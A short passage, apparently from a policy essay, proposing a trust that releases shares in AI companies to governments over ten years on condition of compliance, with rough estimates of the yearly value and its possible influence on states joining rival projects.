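The trust would also have to decide when recipients could sell their shares. Companies that are losing money are unlikely to pay dividends, so a government that cannot sell its shares will have no money from them for chips or schools. If it can sell them all at once, it can take the cash and join a rival. The trust could instead release a tenth of the shares each year for ten years, as long as the state complied.

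Such a trust, if it held 5% of both companies, could release about $14 billion in shares a year at current prices, starting years before a windfall clause would pay much. If that money were divided among a few middle powers, it could influence whether they joined a rival project. If China received all of it, it would still be less than 0.1% of the country's yearly economic output.
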